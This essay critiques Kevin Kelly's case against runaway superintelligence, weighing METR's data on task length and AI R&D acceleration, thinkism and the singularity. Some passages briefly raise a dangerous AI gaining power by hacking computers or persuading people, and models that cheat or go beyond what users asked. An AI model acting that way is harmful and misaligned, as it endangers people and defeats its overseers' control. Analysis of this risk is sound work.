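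Kelly replies that the thesis assumes an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. Two very different machines might reach the same answer, one in a second and the other in a century, but only the first would count as thinking for an animal escaping a predator. He infers that the material a mind runs on affects which kinds of thinking it can do well in real time, so very human-like thought would need something like living tissue. He adds that people think with their whole bodies, including the nerves of the gut. Growing artificial brains would be expensive, and the closer they came to human brains, the more sensible it would be to make a human in nine months instead.

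Kelly is right that the thesis is not about speed. But it doesn't follow that only similar materials can support similar thinking. A different material can be faster as well as slower, and computer scientists generally expect that one ordinary kind of computer can imitate another without becoming astronomically slower. That doesn't guarantee that a silicon copy of a brain would be practical, but Kelly needs a reason to think it would be impractical, and his essay doesn't estimate how much speed would be lost.

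Sam Harris, a writer whom Kelly names among those worried about AI, set out his case in a 2016 TED talk. Harris holds that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, so it doesn't require living tissue. He also thinks machines have an advantage in speed. If electronic circuits ran about a million times faster than biochemical ones, a machine no cleverer than a team of university researchers would do 20,000 years of their work in a week. This calculation is too simple, because a fast circuit may need billions of steps for one thought. Still, Kelly can't easily reject the general idea, since his own list of possible minds starts with one like a human's, "just faster in answering", which he calls the easiest to imagine.

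Cost may not protect human abilities in the way the essay suggests. Making a baby takes nine months, but training a physicist takes another 25 years or so, and nobody can copy the result. A company can train a model once and run thousands of copies. The model very likely reaches its answers differently from a human, which fits Kelly's view that different materials produce different thinking. But as Felten pointed out, a superintelligence only has to outperform a human, not be like one.

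### A Cambrian explosion of minds

Kelly instead expects a great variety of minds that think in unfamiliar ways. He compares this to flight. Inventors started by imitating birds' flapping wings, but they succeeded with a fixed wing and a propeller, which no animal has. He thinks AI will similarly produce kinds of thought that don't exist in nature, and that their strangeness will be their main value. To solve some hard problems, people may first have to invent a new way of thinking and then combine it with their own. Kelly would call the new mind different, though people will want to call it smarter because it helped them with something they couldn't do alone.

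He therefore replaces the intelligence explosion with a "Cambrian explosion", after the period more than 500 million years ago when most of the main groups of animals appear in the fossil record. The essay lists 26 possible minds, adapted from *The Inevitable*. They include a slow mind with an enormous memory, a hive that doesn't know it is a hive, and a mind that needs a protector until it matures. Two others conflict with his argument. One is a "general problem-solving mind" without self-awareness, although he concludes that no AI will be general-purpose. The other can create a greater mind that creates a greater one still, which is Good's intelligence explosion, so the variety he describes doesn't rule out superintelligence.

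Kelly is still associated with the Cambrian image. In *La nueva explosión cámbrica de Kevin Kelly* ("Kevin Kelly's new Cambrian explosion"), published on La Máquina de Von Neumann in October 2026, the Spanish blogger Santiago Sánchez-Migallón discussed a short recent article by Kelly and found it refreshingly different from the usual commentary on AI. Kelly develops the idea furthest in "Swarm Intelligence", a 2026 post on The Technium, where he imagines AI in fifty years as a kind of atmosphere, or a coral reef with thousands of species of minds. Some would be barely as clever as an insect, some would be mathematical geniuses, and most would do dull, narrow jobs. He thinks this is more likely than "one huge AI in the sky".

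Kelly had already written about the thousands of species in 2017, but the reef now also contains "general purpose everyday AIs" that run companies' back offices. *Most Improbable Agent of You* likewise describes the leading models as generalists, trained on everything and aimed at everyone. This is partly a criticism, because Kelly thinks such models give average answers and wants a personal AI as odd as its owner. Even so, he no longer writes as if general-purpose AI were impossible.

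Kelly is also less sure than he was in 2017 about how many dimensions intelligence has. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, Kelly (2026) compares AI developers to the builders of early steam engines, who worked for decades without a theory of heat. He writes that nobody knows how to measure intelligence, or whether it is "one dimension or many". In his 2017 essay, his first claim treated the question as settled, though he admitted near the end that somebody might discover a universal measure. If the answer is unknown, "smarter than humans" may be hard to define, but nobody can yet call it meaningless.

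Kelly is still confident in specialisation. In *New Units of Knowledge*, Kelly (2026) predicts that AIs will hire each other because one will quickly finish a task on which another gets stuck. He adds that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together. He once rejected rankings of this kind, but Felten's baseball comparison explains why this one can work. A group that coordinates well can give each task to its best member, so it is at least as good as any single member at every task.

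Google researchers on the other side of the argument describe a similar picture. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that artificial general intelligence may arrive as a society of agents whose combined abilities exceed those of any one model. They still call the result general intelligence and expect a social intelligence explosion. Kelly's prediction that "no one entity" will do everything better than people then depends on whether such a society counts as one entity. His 2017 list suggests that it can, since it includes a "borg supermind" of many smart minds that know they form a unity.

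## Why does Kelly doubt a runaway superintelligence?

Kelly thinks a machine trying to keep making itself smarter would run into the limits of intelligence, rising costs and the slow pace of real experiments. He also thinks the singularity is a myth that will always seem about to come true. These arguments don't depend on his claim that intelligence has many dimensions, because a mind can improve quickly even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. He published two of them in 2006 and 2008, long before today's AI, and the evidence has changed a great deal since.

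### Does intelligence have a limit?

In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly pointed out that temperature and speed have limits, and inferred that reason must have a limit too. He asked what evidence there was that humans weren't already at or near it.

But a superintelligence only has to be much more intelligent than people, not infinitely intelligent. Speed has a limit, the speed of light, but an airliner still goes about twenty times as fast as the best sprinter. It would also be a strange coincidence if humans were at the maximum. A human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, but a data centre doesn't. Chess programs overtook the human champions long ago, so the limit for at least one skill is well above human level.

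Eight years before the interview, Kelly wrote in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on The Technium, that nothing seemed to prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and "probably (but not as surely)" a smarter one. He bet that it would come from Google, very possibly long before 2045.

Kelly's argument would be stronger if extra intelligence stopped being useful at some point. A bright child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a genius has no advantage. Forecasters can't predict the weather much beyond two weeks, however clever they are, because tiny errors in their measurements keep growing. If most important problems were like these, a superintelligence would have less power than people fear. But engineers and drug designers still find better solutions every year, so they are probably far from the best possible ones.

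Kelly had raised a different doubt in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), where he asked whether humans are clever enough to start the process. A chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but can't build a mind smarter than its own. People might imagine a greater mind but be unable to make one, or they might make one that can't improve on itself.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, replied that chimpanzees fall just short of what technology requires. He estimated that a few tens of thousands of bytes of genetic information gave humans a bigger brain and a thumb suited to making tools. People can also build machines that outperform them. The programmers of AlphaGo, the system that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, could not have beaten him themselves.

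### Exponential inputs and linear progress

In 2017, Kelly accepted that the resources going into AI were growing exponentially, but he found no evidence that the results were. He wrote that AIs were not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels. Each level takes an exponential improvement in computing and algorithms, so exponentially growing effort adds levels at a steady rate. Kelly thought this steady progress was almost the opposite of an explosion, though Kurzweil still expected machines to match humans by 2029.

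A simple formula shows why both men could be right about the past and still disagree about the future. Let *R* be the effective resources behind AI, counting better algorithms as well as computing power. Suppose that each doubling of resources adds one level, so the level is *L* = log₂ *R*. If resources double every year, then after *t* years

*L* = *L*₀ + *t*,

where *L*₀ is the starting level. Progress is linear, as Kurzweil described. But suppose that smarter AI also makes its own resources grow faster, so that the number of levels gained each year is proportional to the current level. Then

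d*L*/d*t* = *kL*, which gives *L* = *L*₀e^(*kt*),

and progress is exponential. If both versions start at level 10 and *k* is 0.1, each gains one level a year at first. After twenty years the first has reached level 30 and the second about level 74. This is only an illustration, since nobody has measured such levels and *k* could fall as discoveries get harder. It does show that steady progress in the past can't rule out an explosion once AI starts speeding up its own development.

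In 2017 nobody had a good way to check Kelly's claim about results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published one in March 2025. Its researchers timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. Between 2019 and 2024 that length doubled about every seven months.

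Progress has since sped up, with later models doubling the length of the tasks they can handle roughly every three or four months. In late 2022, the best models could handle tasks of about 30 seconds. By early 2026, when the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* came out, the record was 12 hours. That was close to the longest METR could measure, because long tasks are expensive to build and check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still rising fast and getting harder to measure.

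This is exponential output by Kelly's definition, and much faster than the rates he ruled out. Still, a task that takes twice as long doesn't necessarily need twice the intelligence. If each doubling counts as one of Kurzweil's levels, the same data show steady progress until recently and then faster progress. The choice of scale doesn't change what the models can do, though, and an assistant that can finish a day's programming is far more useful than one that can finish only half a minute's.

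### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Kelly argued in 2017 that a smart machine couldn't invent a smarter one just by thinking about it. It would also need experiments, data, trial and error, and "weird lines of questioning". Researchers can now test how much AI contributes to this work.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR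 guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

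In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, worked out what a doubling of the pace of progress would imply. She reasoned that progress also comes from more computing power for training, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about ten times because the easy discoveries are made first. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about twelve times, but such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower.

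Karthik Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) attributes less of that acceleration to AI. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, so ten times as much labour gives only about 3.5 times the progress unless the company also buys more computing power for experiments. He argued that Anthropic would have had good reason to buy it, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. His model supports Kelly's point that experiments matter as well as thinking. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still helped cause the acceleration.

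By contrast, Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating parts of the work, but people were still involved. Anthropic may have automated more of its research, or the two companies may be measuring different things.

AI is therefore probably already speeding up its own development in at least one leading company. Kelly had seen no evidence of this in 2017. An explosion would require the pace to keep rising. Cotra calculated that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns. But Cotra pointed out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, because each discovery takes more work than the last. One year of faster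 progress is too short to show whether AI's contribution can grow fast enough to keep raising the pace.

### Thinkism

Kelly's best-known objection is to what he calls thinkism, the belief that lack of intelligence is the main obstacle to progress. In the 2008 post, he imagined people recognising a smarter-than-human AI on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and said "not much" would happen the next day. He was responding to a scenario in which such an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology two days later.

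Kelly replied that nobody can cure ageing by reading every scientific paper and thinking hard. Cells take days, months or years to respond to an experiment, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still need a particle collider. He didn't think simulations would remove the delay. A simulation runs faster than reality only because it leaves something out, so somebody has to check it against the real thing. He repeated most of this argument in 2017 and extended it to the invention of new minds. By then he was more confident that AI would speed up science, but he still didn't expect instant results.

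Kelly is right that simulations need checking, but the parts they leave out often don't matter. Engineers can compare thousands of wing designs on a computer and build only the best few. Protein folding turned out to be a mixed case. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. The experiments did come first, since AlphaFold learned from structures that scientists had spent about fifty years collecting, but those structures contained much more information than people had extracted from them.

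Mathematics is the hardest case for Kelly's argument because proofs don't require experiments. Kelly said in a 2023 interview, *Kevin Kelly, editor, author, and futurist*, that AI had made no real progress in deductive reasoning. But in July 2025 a Google DeepMind model solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad within the time limit. By 2026 Kelly was writing about AIs that prove theorems.

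Medicine is much closer to what Kelly described. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, ending in early 2021. Researchers published results from a 71-patient trial more than four years later, in June 2025. Over twelve weeks, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost about 20. The drug still needed larger and longer trials. If an AI had done all the design work in an afternoon, the time from target to published trial results would have been only about a quarter shorter.

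A better AI could still speed up medicine considerably. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so choosing better candidates would save many years. Companies can also test several drugs at once. Slow trials delay the first cure more than they limit the eventual number of cures.

Kelly's argument gives good reason to doubt a sudden cure for death, but little reassurance about a dangerous AI. Such an AI could become powerful without understanding ageing, by writing software, breaking into computers or persuading people. It would learn within seconds or hours whether these attempts had worked.

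### The singularity that is always near

In 2006 Kelly argued that the singularity is partly an illusion created by graphs. An exponential curve looks almost flat and then shoots upwards, but the apparent turning point depends on where the graph ends. Extending the graph by ten years makes the part that looked vertical look flat. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the graph in 1800, the singularity would have seemed to be arriving then.

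Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth is smooth but said its effects can still be explosive. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. The internet's later doubling from 10 million to 20 million looked the same on the curve but had far greater consequences. He also said "singularity" referred to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see past, not to a point of infinite growth.

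Kelly is right that an exponential curve doesn't give a date for the singularity. Some faster kinds of growth do, at least on paper. If the level of AI, *L*, grew at a rate proportional to its square, so that d*L*/d*t* = *kL*², it would reach infinity after 1/(*kL*₀) years, where *L*₀ is the starting level. No real machine could reach infinity, but it might improve enormously before the formula stopped applying. In any case, Vinge based the singularity on the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which would matter whatever the shape of the curve.

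Kelly's other argument is that people can recognise a change this deep only after it has happened. He told a joke about a caveman at a campfire who tries to convince the others that they are talking, but they have no idea what he means. In 2008 he predicted that people would wonder why the singularity had never come, and later realise that it already had. He made the same argument in a September 2026 conversation with the writer Nils Gilman, who recounts that Kelly called language a singularity that no caveman could have announced.

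Language probably developed over many generations, so it isn't surprising that nobody noticed. But people do notice changes that happen within a few years. The physicists who watched the first atomic explosion in July 1945 knew immediately that something had changed. METR's researchers are trying to detect an acceleration in AI while it is happening, and other people can dispute their figures. A singularity that nobody can recognise until it is over would be harder to test.

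Kelly also compares the singularity to the Rapture, the belief that Christ will lift believers straight to heaven. He told Gilman that the phrase "rapture of the nerds" had some truth to it, because people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill them all, with "nothing in between". This is a fair criticism of people who ignore ordinary outcomes, including the gradual improvement that Kelly calls protopia. But a forecast can resemble a religious belief and still be correct, and people can worry about a machine they can't control without expecting immortality.

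### How seriously does Kelly take the risk?

Kelly ended his 2017 essay by admitting that he could be wrong. He thought some kind of AI singularity was highly unlikely, but put the chance at "greater than zero". He supported the broad aims of OpenAI and others who wanted to build friendly AI with human-like values. He compared the danger to an asteroid strike, which would be catastrophic. He thought that risk justified supporting the B612 Foundation, which works to protect Earth from asteroids, but shouldn't govern decisions about climate change, space travel or city planning.

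In the 2023 interview, Kelly said that AIs should have better values than the average person and be less racist and selfish. He thought programming these values would be easy because it was "just more code", but agreeing on what "better" means would be hard. People do disagree about that, but programming the values isn't easy either. Developers train a language model on examples and feedback rather than writing its values line by line, then test whether it behaves as they intended. Google DeepMind's October report has a section on checking models for cheating and for going beyond what users asked.

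The comparison with asteroids also has two weaknesses. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth from craters and sky surveys, but nobody has a similar record for superintelligence. Companies are also working to make AI more capable, whereas nobody is trying to make an asteroid impact more likely. Kelly didn't say how he arrived at "highly unlikely". In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this decade above ten percent. Gilman doubted that the number came from any real calculation.

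Even if Kelly is right that the probability is low, how much effort the risk deserves also depends on how many people could die, how much the work would reduce the danger, and whether people could still do it later. If AI had a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss would be eight million lives, about seven times the number of people who die on the world's roads each year. Kelly is right that a remote risk shouldn't decide every other policy, but it can still deserve far more money and attention than its probability alone would suggest.
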